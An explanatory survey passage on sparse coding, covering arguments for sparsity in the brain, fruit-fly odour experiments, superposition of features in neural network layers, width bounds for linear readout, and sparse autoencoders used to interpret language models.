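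The reply also makes the theory harder to test, because a model that can become either more or less sparse predicts neither trend. *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* (2025) describes a spiking model of V1 with a similar limitation. The model has separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons, each of which adjusts to a target firing rate. After training, its activity was sparse and decorrelated, but not when the researchers set a high target rate. Sparseness in models like this partly reflects a number that the researchers choose, so a test would need an independent measurement of the target rate in the cortex.

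Other researchers have instead changed the assumption that the units are independent. Yun, Belsten and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models*, call it a severe limitation, because edges in natural images tend to continue along a line, so a unit is more likely to be active when units for neighbouring, aligned edges are. They added a term for pairs of units to the penalty,

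$$\sum_j \lambda_j |a_j| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} M_{ij}\,a_i a_j$$

where the values cannot be negative. A negative $M_{ij}$ makes it cheaper for units $i$ and $j$ to be active together, and a positive one makes it more expensive. The model learns these numbers along with the dictionary by removing noise from images. It alternates between inferring the code of a noisy image and adjusting the dictionary and $M$ so that the reconstruction is closer to the clean original.

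Trained on natural images, the model learned to make units for edges along the same line excite each other. This resembles the long-range connections in the upper layers of V1, which link neurons that prefer similar orientations. The model also restored noisy images far better than standard sparse coding, and filled in contours that the noise had almost hidden. After training, many of its units had no direct connection to the image and responded only to other units.

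A model of this type can explain dependence between neurons, which counts as a flaw in standard sparse coding. Berkes and colleagues had similarly suggested that connections within the cortex use the wider scene to resolve ambiguous details. Comparing the model's activity at different stages of training with recordings from young and adult ferrets would test whether it explains the developmental trend as well as the wiring.

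## Why sparsity is imposed on a representation

It is unclear from cortical recordings how far brains use sparse codes, but there are general reasons to want a code to be sparse. *Sparse coding of sensory inputs* (Olshausen and Field, 2004) lists four possible advantages. Sparse codes let an associative memory store more patterns, as in Willshaw's net. They also make the structure of natural signals explicit, are easier for later stages to read, and save energy. Another reason is that an overcomplete dictionary allows many codes for the same input, and sparsity is a way to choose among them.

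### Choosing one code

The argument from choice goes as follows:

1. With an overcomplete dictionary, infinitely many codes can rebuild the same input exactly.
2. Reconstruction error cannot choose between those codes, because it is zero for all of them.
3. A description of the input needs one code.
4. So some further constraint has to choose, and sparsity can do it.

Constraints other than sparsity can also select one code from the many that reproduce an input, so the need to choose doesn't by itself justify sparsity. *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit* (Chen, Donoho and Saunders, 2001) discusses the method of frames, which picks the code with the smallest sum of squares, as a Gaussian prior does. This code is always unique, and a single matrix multiplication computes it.

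However, the method of frames usually misses a sparse code even when one exists. In the three-vector dictionary, it encodes even the basis vector $d_1 = (1, 0)$ with all three units active, as $(0.82, -0.24, 0.30)$. Chen and colleagues show this problem with a signal made of a single vector from a wavelet packet dictionary, a large collection of short waves. The method activates the units for most of the basis vectors that overlap with the signal. For signals of 1,024 numbers, this dictionary is about ten times overcomplete, and the unit whose vector produced the signal gets only a tenth of its true value.

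This reply assumes that the input came from one vector. If all three were present, with strengths 0.82, −0.24 and 0.30, they would add up to the same input, $(1, 0)$. The method of frames would then recover these strengths, while L1 minimisation would return $(1, 0, 0)$ and miss two of the three causes.

Another possible constraint is to require nonnegative values. Beyeler and colleagues explain that this encourages basis vectors that represent parts, such as the eyes and nose of a face, because values can no longer cancel each other out. But it does not always give a sparse code, and it may not narrow the options to a single code. In the earlier example, all three codes that rebuilt $(1.2, 1.6)$ exactly are nonnegative. Whether sparsity is the right constraint therefore depends on how the inputs arise.

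### Few causes out of many

Földiák and Endres point out that an image with millions of pixels has relatively few causes, such as the objects in the scene and their positions. These come from a very large set of potential causes, so a code with one unit for each potential cause would be sparse. Looking for sparse codes may therefore be a good way to find the causes.

Barlow's 1972 paper included a similar idea among its five "dogmas" about the brain. According to Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*, this dogma is that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with the fewest active neurons. Field's *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?* (1994) examined whether natural images suit such a code. Across 55 natural scenes, the code's kurtosis was highest when its bandwidths matched those of cells in the mammalian visual cortex.

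Field's result is evidence that natural images have sparse codes, but not that the units of those codes represent causes. Even if a code for causes would be sparse, a code made of random sparse patterns is sparse too, and its units don't represent causes. The basis vectors that sparse coding learns from photographs are mostly edges, which are effects of objects and lighting. The method did recover the true components of artificial images, but Olshausen and Field had built those images from sparse components.

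A more serious objection is that some real properties are present in nearly every input, and causes often come in groups. In both cases, the L1 penalty can favor merging separate causes into one basis vector. Suppose causes A and B have unit basis vectors at right angles, and each has strength 1 when present. An input with both then has an L1 norm of 2. If a unit vector halfway between the two replaces B's vector in the dictionary, the same input needs only a single coefficient of 1.41. But an input with B alone then needs 1.41 of the merged vector and −1 of A's, which raises its L1 norm from 1 to 2.41. The replacement lowers the average penalty if A is present in more than 71% of the inputs that contain B. A property present in nearly every input meets this condition with almost any other cause.

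Subtracting the average input before coding removes constant properties, but not those that are always present with varying strength. Yun and colleagues instead modeled the correlations by adding terms for pairs of units to the penalty. Földiák and Endres respond more generally that sparseness is not an ultimate goal. A crowded scene can have a dense code that adds together sparse codes for the separate objects. This is reasonable, but it means the argument for sparsity works best for causes that are rare and roughly independent.

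### Easier readout

Another argument for sparsity is that it makes a code easier for the next stage to use. A function is linearly separable if a single threshold unit, the simple reader from earlier, can compute it. Földiák notes that a much larger fraction of all input-output functions is linearly separable with sparse codes than with dense ones. If an earlier stage converts dense inputs into sparse codes, a single layer with a simple learning rule is therefore more likely to be able to learn the required function.

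For example, the reader cannot detect that exactly one of two input units is on, but it can if the input is first expanded into four units, one for each combination of the two inputs. The reader then gives a weight of 1 to the units for "only the first" and "only the second", and 0 to the other two. *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* (2020) describes a less tailored expansion that roughly matches the sensory systems of several organisms. This expansion multiplies the input by random weights to produce a much longer list of values, then keeps only the positions of the $k$ largest.

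However, a code can be easy to read without being sparse. Földiák and Endres point out that any invertible linear transformation of a code allows the same linear readout. One such transformation turns the four codes in the example, for neither, only the second, only the first and both, into

$$\left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12, \tfrac12\right),\ \left(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12\right),\ \left(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12\right),\ \left(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, \tfrac12\right)$$

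Every unit is now active for every input, but a reader with weights $(1, 0, 0, -1)$ gets totals of 0, 1, 1 and 0, so it still makes the distinction. The nonlinear step that created the four units is what makes this possible. Sparse codes may still be easier for a simple learning rule, because only a few weights matter for each item.

A random expansion also increases noise, and the increase is larger for sparser codes. *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations* (Babadi and Sompolinsky, 2014) studies inputs that form clusters, where each cluster is one stimulus and the spread within it is noise. In a lecture for MIT OpenCourseWare, Sompolinsky measures the noise on a scale from 0, for no variation, to 1, where a noisy input resembles its original no more than an unrelated input does. For Gaussian random weights and an input noise of 0.2, the noise in the code is 0.41 if half the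 units are active, 0.53 if 5% are, and 0.63 if 1% are. Sparser codes are noisier because they need a higher threshold, which most of the active units pass only narrowly, so a small change in the input switches many of them off.

Random expansion also preserves some structure from the smaller input layer. If 100 inputs feed 1,000 units, the codes spread over all 1,000 dimensions but vary more along 100 of them than random sparse codes would. As a result, some clusters end up unusually close together. Greater sparsity reduces this crowding but amplifies noise, so a linear readout makes the fewest errors at an intermediate level of sparsity. With noisy inputs, adding units reduces the error only until it levels off above zero.

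Babadi and Sompolinsky found that highly sparse codes work well if the weights reflect the clusters instead of being random, because such weights reduce both the noise and the excess overlap. The case for sparse expansion is therefore strongest when its weights are learned from the inputs.

Other models make it less certain that the benefit comes from sparseness itself. *Sparse synaptic connectivity is required for decorrelation and pattern separation* examined networks modelled on the cerebellum, which spreads its inputs over a much larger number of cells. Networks with few connections per unit learned faster and densely connected ones did not, although both kinds had similarly sparse activity on average. In *Sensorimotor transformation via sparse coding*, a network learned to combine visual signals with signals about body position only when its code was sparse, but the dense network used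 for comparison had no threshold, so the difference may come from the nonlinearity alone.

### An experiment with fruit flies

The most direct evidence that sparse codes help an animal comes from fruit flies. Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014), in *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*, studied the mushroom body, where flies store memories of odours. Many of the neurons that carry odour signals to the mushroom body respond to most odours, but only about 5% to 10% of its main neurons, the Kenyon cells, respond to any one odour. On each side of the brain, a single large neuron called APL helps keep this activity low. Kenyon cells excite APL, which inhibits all of them in return.

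Lin and colleagues blocked APL with a protein that stops a neuron's output at high temperatures. Kenyon cell responses then became broader and more alike across odours. To test learning, they gave each fly electric shocks along with one odour, and five minutes later let it choose between that odour and another.

In the hard test, both odours were mixtures of the same two chemicals, one in a ratio of 4 to 1 and the other 1 to 4. In the easy test, the second odour was a chemical whose Kenyon cell code stayed distinct from the mixture's even without APL. At 32 °C, flies with both APL neurons blocked did as well as the controls in the easy test but worse in the hard one. At 21 °C, where the protein has no effect, the same flies matched the controls in the hard test too.

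The design makes this strong evidence that APL matters for telling similar odours apart. The genetic method affected both APL neurons, one or neither at random in 694 flies that otherwise had the same genes. The researchers found out each fly's group by dissecting it after the test.

It is weaker evidence about sparseness because, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, the block might impair learning in some other way. A decisive test would have activated chosen sets of Kenyon cells directly, which was not possible at the time. Prisco, Deimel and colleagues (2021), in *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity*, later showed that APL also evens out activity in the region where odour signals enter the mushroom body, so blocking APL probably changes more than sparseness. Learning suffered only when the block made two odours' codes more similar, and Lin and colleagues conclude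 that sparse coding matters only insofar as it separates the codes.

Too much inhibition can also impair learning. Earlier studies found that partly reducing APL's inhibitory signal can improve learning. When Lin and colleagues repeated this treatment, it slightly raised Kenyon cell activity but did not make the code less sparse. *Functional architecture of reward learning in mushroom body extrinsic neurons* reports that fly larvae learned worse after researchers strongly reduced or strongly increased APL's activity. The paper suggests that an odour does not stand out from its background without the inhibition, while too much inhibition may silence the Kenyon cells.

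### The energy cost of activity

A neuron uses much more energy when it fires than when it rests. Because a brain's energy supply is limited, it benefits from representing the same information with fewer spikes. William Levy and Robert Baxter formalized this in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes* (1996) by asking what level of activity gives the most information per unit of energy.

An independent on/off neuron that is on with probability $p$ carries at most

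$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. If an active neuron uses $r$ times as much energy as an inactive one, the best $p$ maximises $H(p)/(1 - p + rp)$, and it satisfies $p = (1-p)^r$. With $r = 1$ the best code is dense, with half of the neurons active. With $r = 10$ the best fraction is 16.5%, and with $r = 100$ it is 3.3%, which gives about 2.5 times as much information per unit of energy as the dense code. Peter Lennie estimated the real cost of spikes in *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003). He concluded that the energy supply of the human cortex may allow fewer than 1% of its neurons to be substantially active at once.

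Giving common items the sparsest patterns also saves energy, as Földiák and Endres note. Eight units have 8 patterns with one active unit and 28 with two, enough for 36 items. If the 8 most common items make up 90% of the inputs and get the single-unit patterns, the average number of active units is 1.1. With random assignment, the expected average is 1.8.

One objection to the energy argument is that it applies to brains and not to codes that a computer calculates. A program saves time and storage by skipping zeros, but finding the code with ISTA can take more computation than this saves. The energy argument also gives no reason to prefer meaningful units, since random sparse patterns use just as little energy.

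Sparse activity can help a network for reasons other than saving energy. *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* found that training networks on noisy inputs leads to units that fire sparsely, because the noise acts like extra terms in the training objective. Networks trained to reconstruct noisy photographs developed units with receptive fields like those of biological neurons.

### Why sparsity needs reconstruction

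A sparsity penalty alone does not produce a useful code, because L1 is lowest when every unit is zero. Földiák and Endres point out that a penalty on each unit's activity also permits a code in which all the units are perfectly correlated. If 100 units always switch on and off together and are on for 5% of inputs, each unit is highly selective, but the code has only two states and carries 0.29 bits. If the units were independent and each still on for 5% of inputs, the code would carry 28.6 bits.

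The need to reconstruct the input rules out the correlated code, in which every unit has the same value $v$. The reconstruction would be $v(d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_m)$, which is always a multiple of one vector, so the error would be large for most inputs.

The reconstruction term is not enough on its own either. If $\lambda$ is zero and the basis vectors span the input space, the dictionary can rebuild every input perfectly, whether its vectors are edges, single pixels or random patterns. The residual is then always zero, so the learning rule never changes the dictionary. With both terms in the objective, the dictionary has to change until a few units are enough to rebuild a typical input.

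Some methods keep the units different from one another without reconstructing the input. Földiák's 1990 network, for example, uses local rules for inhibition and thresholds like those in SAILnet. In simulations, it learned a sparse code that lost little information and used fewer active units for familiar patterns than for new ones.

### Whether sparse codes help with later tasks

A code can rebuild images well without being useful for another task, such as recognising the objects in them. Sparse coding had been outperforming vector quantisation in image recognition. Adam Coates and Andrew Ng tested whether this was because of its dictionaries or because of how it computes codes in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization* (2011). They combined several ways of training a dictionary with several ways of computing codes, and gave the codes to a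 classifier.

The method of computing the codes mattered more than the method of learning the dictionary. Dictionaries produced by fast vector quantisation, or made of small patches picked at random from the training images, worked about as well as those from sparse coding. The encoding could often be simple. One successful encoder took the dot product of the input with every basis vector and applied a soft threshold, much like the first step of ISTA. Full sparse coding had its clearest advantage when there were few labelled examples to train the classifier.

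This weakens one common reason for trusting a learned dictionary, which is that it succeeds in a later task. Random patches of photographs also worked, though a patch of one photograph is unlikely to be a cause of others, so success is poor evidence that the basis vectors are the true causes. The result fits the readout argument better, because a nonlinear expansion can help a linear classifier without a carefully trained dictionary. Deep networks soon overtook these methods at recognising images, but theorists still study what untrained expansions can do. *Optimal rates for density and mode estimation with expand-and-sparsify representations* (Sinha and Tosh) shows that a simple linear function of a sparse code with random weights can estimate how common different kinds of input are.

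### What sparsity costs

A sparse code can represent fewer patterns than a dense code with the same number of units, so Földiák notes that no method can convert every dense pattern into a sparse one without using more units. For example, 100 independent input bits, each on half the time, need at least 350 units if each unit is on for 5% of inputs, and about 1,240 if each is on for 1%. The primary visual cortex has roughly a hundred times as many neurons as the optic nerve has fibres. Instead of using more units, a sparse code can lose detail in patterns that rarely occur, which may be why people distinguish natural images much better than patterns of random dots.

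The researcher also has to choose $\lambda$ or $k$, which affects which basis vectors the method learns as well as how many are active. With an L1 penalty, a cause that is always weaker than $\lambda$ never activates a unit of its own, so the method cannot learn a basis vector for it. At $\lambda = 0.1$, a faint texture with a strength of at most 0.08 would stay in the residual no matter how many images contained it.

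Fixing $k$ instead gives every input the same number of active units, so an input with more than $k$ causes can't have a unit for each, and one with fewer activates units it does not need. Setting $k$ too low also mixes features, as in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments.

Beyeler and colleagues treat the number of basis vectors as another setting to find by experiment. Too few give a poor reconstruction, while too many let the dictionary fit noise in the training inputs and do worse on new ones, so a researcher can choose the number that gives the lowest error on new inputs. Researchers can't choose $\lambda$ this way because, for a fixed dictionary, lowering it never makes the reconstruction worse, even on new inputs, so they would always end up with the densest code. They need some other criterion, such as performance on a later task, and the best value for one task may not suit another.

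## Superposition: sparse features stored in dense activations

A sparse code needs many units, but a layer of a neural network has a fixed number of them, typically a few thousand in a large language model, and most are active for every token. Such a layer can still carry a sparse code. The code is then a longer list, separate from the unit values, with one entry for each feature and few entries that are not zero. Multiplying this list, $a$, by a matrix $D$ with fewer rows than columns gives the activation vector:

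$$x = Da$$

This is the sparse coding equation without the error, with $n$ units, $m$ features and $m > n$. In the three-vector dictionary used earlier, the code $(0, 0, 5)$ has one active feature but gives the vector $(3, 4)$, in which both units are active. Similarly, if 20 of 100,000 features are active and their directions have no special relation to the units, nearly every unit in a 1,000-unit layer has a nonzero value.

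Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions, with each feature represented by a direction. At most $n$ directions can be at right angles to each other in $n$ dimensions, so with more than $n$ features, some directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, meaning that the dot product of the activation vector $x$ with one feature's direction also picks up part of every other active feature whose direction overlaps it.

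The equation relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each feature has a direction and that the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's value. The hypothesis doesn't require superposition, since ten features in a layer of 1,000 units could all have directions at right angles to one another.

Word embeddings, the vectors that represent words, gave early support for the idea that features correspond to directions. As Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) recall in *Toy Models of Superposition*, subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tried a similar test on a vision network, using pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and both together. The sum of the activation vectors for the separate pictures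 was close to the vector for the combined picture. Over ten such examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline, while adding up the pixels gave no significant match. This supports additivity for whole objects, but ten examples can't show that every feature has a direction.

Some features seem not to be linear. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes language models that represent the days of the week and the months as circles in a plane. Moving the activation within that plane changes the model's answers to questions about dates, though correlated one-dimensional features compressed into a layer could also form a circle. It is therefore much safer to claim that some features are linear than that all of them are.

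### Composition and superposition

Hinton (1986) described a distributed representation as a pattern over many units, where each unit helps to represent many items. Olah (2023) argues in *Distributed Representations* that this term covers two strategies, composition and superposition. He illustrates them with coloured shapes that Thorpe used in 1989 to compare neural codes. Four colours and four shapes give 16 possible objects, which three of Thorpe's codes would represent as follows.

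| Thorpe's name | Units | Units on per object | What one unit stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | 1 | One coloured shape |
| Semi-local | 8 | 2 | One colour or one shape |
| High-distributed | 4 | 2 on average | Nothing by itself |

The semi-local code composes features, so a green square turns on both the unit for green and the unit for square, and whatever a later layer learns about green applies to every green object. However, a single threshold unit reading this code can't make some distinctions. For example, it can't respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. The weights for the two wanted objects add up to the same total as the weights for the two unwanted ones, so the wanted two can't both be above the threshold while the unwanted two stay below it. With a local code, the unit could respond to any such combination of objects.

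Composition also becomes ambiguous when several objects are present at once. A blue triangle and a red square activate the same four units as a blue square and a red triangle. This is the binding problem, which Klindt and colleagues identify as an open challenge for additive representations in general.

The four-unit code uses superposition. It gives each of the 16 objects an arbitrary binary number, so it represents four times as many objects as it has units. It shares the drawbacks of other dense codes, so a linear readout generally cannot pick out all the green objects.

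The two strategies compete because they use up the same supply of patterns. Take the earlier example of 40 on/off units, with $2^{40}$ or about $10^{12}$ patterns. If features can combine freely, $m$ features need $2^m$ patterns, so 40 units can hold only 40 of them. If only one feature is ever present, the same units can hold about $10^{12}$. Between these extremes, suppose exactly four features are present at a time. The number of possible sets is $\binom{m}{4}$, which stays below $2^{40}$ up to about 2,270 features. Sparsity therefore lets composition and superposition coexist, since the combinations that never occur leave patterns free for other features. (This count is a ceiling, and says nothing about how hard the patterns are to read.)

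Thorpe's fourth code, which is semi-distributed, mixes the strategies. Units A and B together represent green, and units D and E together represent square. Because an object has one colour and one shape, colours can share units with other colours, and shapes with other shapes, and the code can still represent a colour and a shape together.

The older view puts all of these codes on one scale from local to distributed. The codes in the table fall in order by activity ratio, at 6%, 25% and 50%, and the ratio is still useful for predicting interference or energy use. But it describes the units, and in a layer with superposition the sparsity is in the features. An activation vector made from one feature and another made from 100 can both have every unit active. In Olah's account, better generalisation comes from composition and more items per unit from superposition, and more of either leaves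 less room for the other. The single scale obscures this trade-off because it suggests that a more distributed code gives both benefits. Olah offered the distinction between composition and superposition in an informal note and did not claim it was new.

### The toy model

Whether training ever produces superposition was unclear until Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks with known features. They generated lists of feature values in which each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A matrix $D$ compressed the list into fewer dimensions, and the network tried to rebuild it with

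$$\hat{a} = \mathrm{ReLU}(D^\top D a + b)$$

where ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, and $b$ is a learned bias for each feature. The training loss was the squared error, weighted by an importance that the researchers assigned to each feature.

In one experiment, a network had to store 20 features in 5 dimensions. When the features were almost always active, the network stored the five most important ones at right angles and ignored the rest, much as PCA would. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them, and the less important features began to overlap before the most important ones did. At first the extra features formed antipodal pairs, which point in opposite directions. The same network without the ReLU stored five features at every level of sparsity.

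Interference causes less error when features are sparse. Suppose three features are represented in two dimensions by directions 120° apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −0.5. If only one feature is active, with strength 1, the dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU removes the negative values and the reconstruction is perfect. Rare features are usually active alone, so their overlap causes errors only when several are active together. Those errors can be large. If all three features are active with equal strength, their directions cancel and the vector is the same as when no feature is active. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference, but it lowers the values of active features.

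With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, Elhage and colleagues calculated how much of a dimension each feature occupied:

$$\frac{\|d_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{d}_i \cdot d_j)^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\hat{d}_i$ is $d_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1. Features in antipodal pairs score 1/2, those in the triangle above 2/3 and those in a regular pentagon 2/5. The trained features clustered at such fractions. Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly specific to their model, and later results support this. Other researchers found one large overlapping block when they used a different loss, and clusters and cycles when the features were correlated.

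The benefit of sharing dimensions also depends on the distribution of the feature values. Shi and colleagues describe an analysis of a related model with a quadratic objective, in which sharing helps only if the values have heavier tails than a normal distribution. The same property lets sparse coding find edges where PCA does not.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition has two features stored in a single unit. Each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Their directions are 1 and −1, so the unit's activation is $x = a_1 - a_2$.

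A ReLU reader takes the positive part of $x$ as $a_1$ and the positive part of $-x$ as $a_2$. It is right when neither feature is on and when only one is. When both are on, $x$ is 0 and the reader wrongly reports that both are off. This happens with probability $p^2$, so the mean squared error for each feature is $p^2$. The variance of each feature is $p(1-p)$, and the share of it that the reader explains is

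$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

A linear readout can only multiply $x$ by a number and add a constant. Half of the variance of $x$ comes from $a_2$, so the squared correlation between $x$ and $a_1$ is 1/2 for any $p$.

| $p$ | ReLU reader | Best linear reader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.5 |

The ReLU reader approaches perfect recovery as the features become rarer, while the linear reader never improves. Above $p = 1/3$ the linear reader is better, but sharing the unit is then a poor choice, because a layer that stores only $a_1$ and uses the constant $p$ as its estimate of $a_2$ has a total error of $p(1-p)$, which is lower than the $2p^2$ of the shared unit with the ReLU reader.

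This limits what researchers can learn from linear probes, the linear readers they train to test whether a layer contains a property. A poor score does not show that the feature is absent, since a probe for $a_1$ would explain only half the variance in a layer that stores it almost perfectly. A probe can also score well on a property that is not one of the network's features. In Thorpe's local code, a probe that adds up the four red units detects red without error, although the code's only features are coloured shapes.

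Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size while varying the sparsity and the importance of the second feature. Depending on these values, the network ignored the second feature, stored it opposite the first, or gave it the only dimension. The changes between these outcomes were abrupt, and a calculation comparing the candidate solutions predicted the same pattern.

### How wide a layer must be

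With many features, the required width depends mainly on how the features are decoded and how many are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, therefore split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that $x = Da$. Linear accessibility means that a fixed linear map can also recover every feature value from $x$, with error below some tolerance $\varepsilon$. They asked what width makes this possible for every code with at most $k$ active features, whose values are between −1 and 1.

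Their construction uses random directions. If their coherence is $\mu$, then $k$ active features can disturb the reading of any feature by at most $k\mu$, so $\mu = \varepsilon/k$ is small enough. Random directions achieve this when $n$ is of the order of $\log m/\mu^2$, which gives a sufficient width of

$$n = O\!\left(\frac{k^2 \log m}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

No arrangement can do much better. Garg and colleagues proved that, at a fixed tolerance, $n$ must be at least on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$, even if the reading vectors differ from the feature directions. The matrix of dot products between reading vectors and feature directions has rank at most $n$, so when $n$ is too small, some reading vector must overlap noticeably with at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of these overlaps have the same sign, and activating those $k$ features together pushes the reading's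 error past the tolerance.

Recovering $k$ active features out of $m$ by sparse optimisation, such as L1 minimisation, requires a width of only about $k\log(m/k)$, as in compressed sensing. Doubling $k$ therefore roughly doubles the required width, while it nearly quadruples the width required for a linear readout. In both cases, the number of features that can be stored grows exponentially with width if $k$ stays fixed.

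Adding a bias and a ReLU to the linear reader does not remove the near-quadratic growth. A ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, so if it can separate the inputs that contain a feature from those that don't, a plain threshold can too. This does not contradict the ReLU's success in one dimension, because the score there was an average that rare failures hardly affected, while Garg and colleagues allow no failures.

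Vompa (2026) drops that requirement in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*. For any one set of $k$ active features and randomly drawn directions, linear reading succeeds with high probability at a width of about $k\log m$. The interfering contributions have random signs and mostly cancel, so their total grows with $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$. For a million features with 20 active, a tolerance of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the formulas give these widths.

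| Reader | Guarantee | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Every set of 20 features | 103,000 |
| Linear | Any one set of 20 features | 3,100 |
| L1 minimisation | Almost every set of 20 features | 320 |

The two linear figures are widths that proofs show to be sufficient, so a real layer may need less. The last figure comes from Bruckstein and colleagues' threshold for Gaussian dictionaries. For a language model, a guarantee for typical inputs is probably more relevant than one for every conceivable input. But Vompa assumes random directions, and training may give similar directions to features that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December". The overlap helps when both are present but may cause errors on an unusual combination such as "Christmas in July".

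A layer also has to compute with its features, which takes more neurons than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit on networks that output the logical AND of chosen pairs of on/off features. Storing $M$ such outputs takes a width on the order of $\log M$ if few are active at once. A network design of fixed depth and precision that can be set to compute any ordering of the outputs needs a width at least on the order of $\sqrt{M\log M}$.

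### Evidence from trained networks

Researchers proposed superposition largely to explain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are common in language models, but they are weak evidence for superposition because they can also arise in other ways, which Shi and colleagues list.

If two features have a unit each, rotating the layer's coordinates by 45° is enough to make both units respond to both features. The feature directions stay at right angles, so they don't interfere. Units can also come to respond to several features by chance. Lecomte and colleagues found that in networks with at least as many units as features, random starting weights sometimes assign several features to one unit, and a sparsity penalty or noise can then keep them there. The labels people give to neurons may also be unreliable. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the inputs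 that most strongly activate a random direction form a coherent pattern about as often as those for a trained neuron. Shi and colleagues conclude that no one has yet measured how much each of these explanations contributes in a trained model.

Gurnee and colleagues found more specific evidence in the Pythia family of language models. In early layers, single neurons responded to a particular compound word but also to unrelated phrases. For one compound, summing the activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from other word combinations. Features in superposition should behave this way. But the experiment did not count features, so it does not establish that the layer stores more of them than it has neurons.

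Liu and colleagues found further evidence in how loss changes with model size. They argued from a toy model that strong superposition makes the loss proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of activation dimensions, because the squared dot product of two random directions averages $1/n$. When they fitted the losses of open-weight language models, they got an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. They treated each token as a feature and examined only the final layer, which turns activations into token predictions, so the result is little evidence about the intermediate layers. The close match also does not show that interference causes the loss.

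Comparisons between networks offer indirect support for superposition. Two networks could store the same features along different directions, which would make their neurons look less alike than their features. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2026) found that replacing neurons with sparse autoencoder latents typically made toy networks match each other better. They found similar improvements between vision networks and between networks and brain recordings. Superposition predicts this, but sparse latents could also match better for other reasons, such as separating features that were rotated relative to the neurons but not in superposition.

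In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) derived a test of the linear representation hypothesis. They assumed that every activation vector is a sum of at most $k$ directions from a fixed set that allows the code to be recovered. If the features occur in rich enough combinations, any smaller set that describes the vectors exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once. It also follows that larger sparse autoencoders should keep the common features that smaller ones find and add rarer ones. In two text embedding models, about 70% of the latents in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 latents. This supports the hypothesis, since many researchers expected latents to split into narrower ones as autoencoders grew. It doesn't prove that the directions are the network's own, because autoencoders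 trained by the same method could also share the same mistakes.

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, write that "ample evidence" suggests that networks linearly represent more concepts than they have neurons. Shi and colleagues' more cautious view seems better founded. The evidence that many features have directions is good, but their definition of superposition also requires that the directions overlap and that a single reader recover all the features to a stated accuracy. Toy models can meet that test because their features are known. In a trained network, researchers first have to estimate the features, and the size of the dictionary they use is not a count of the network's features. The Gemma Scope team, which released a large collection of sparse autoencoders, notes that 30 million latents would not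 establish 30 million features, because many latents probably overlap.

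## Sparse autoencoders: sparse coding with a learned encoder

Finding the features of a trained network is a dictionary learning problem. Researchers have the activation vectors $x$ and need both the dictionary $D$ and the codes $a$. Sparse coding can find both, but it solves a separate optimisation problem for every input, and ISTA took 96 steps to settle on one active unit for an input as simple as $(1.2, 1.6)$. A language model produces an activation vector for every token, and the training data for one dictionary can run to billions of tokens. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the optimisation with an encoder, a function with learned weights that computes the code in a single pass. This is a form of amortised inference, so called because the computation used to train the encoder is spread over all the inputs it later encodes.

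### Encoder, decoder and loss

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) describe a standard version that they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. They first rescale the activation vectors so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions, $n$. The SAE then works in three steps.

1. The encoder multiplies the vector by a matrix $W$ with one row per latent, adds a bias for each latent, and sets negative results to zero: $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$.
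2. The decoder adds up the basis vectors in the proportions given by the code, plus a fixed vector $c$ that is the same for every input: $\hat{x} = Da + c$.
3. During training, the loss compares the result with the original vector and charges for activity:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j a_j\|d_j\|$$

Gradient descent adjusts $W$, $b$, $D$ and $c$ together to lower the average loss, rather than alternating between finding codes and updating the dictionary. Each latent's row of $W$ determines when it fires, and its column of $D$ determines what it adds to the reconstruction. These two vectors often start out identical but can become different during training.

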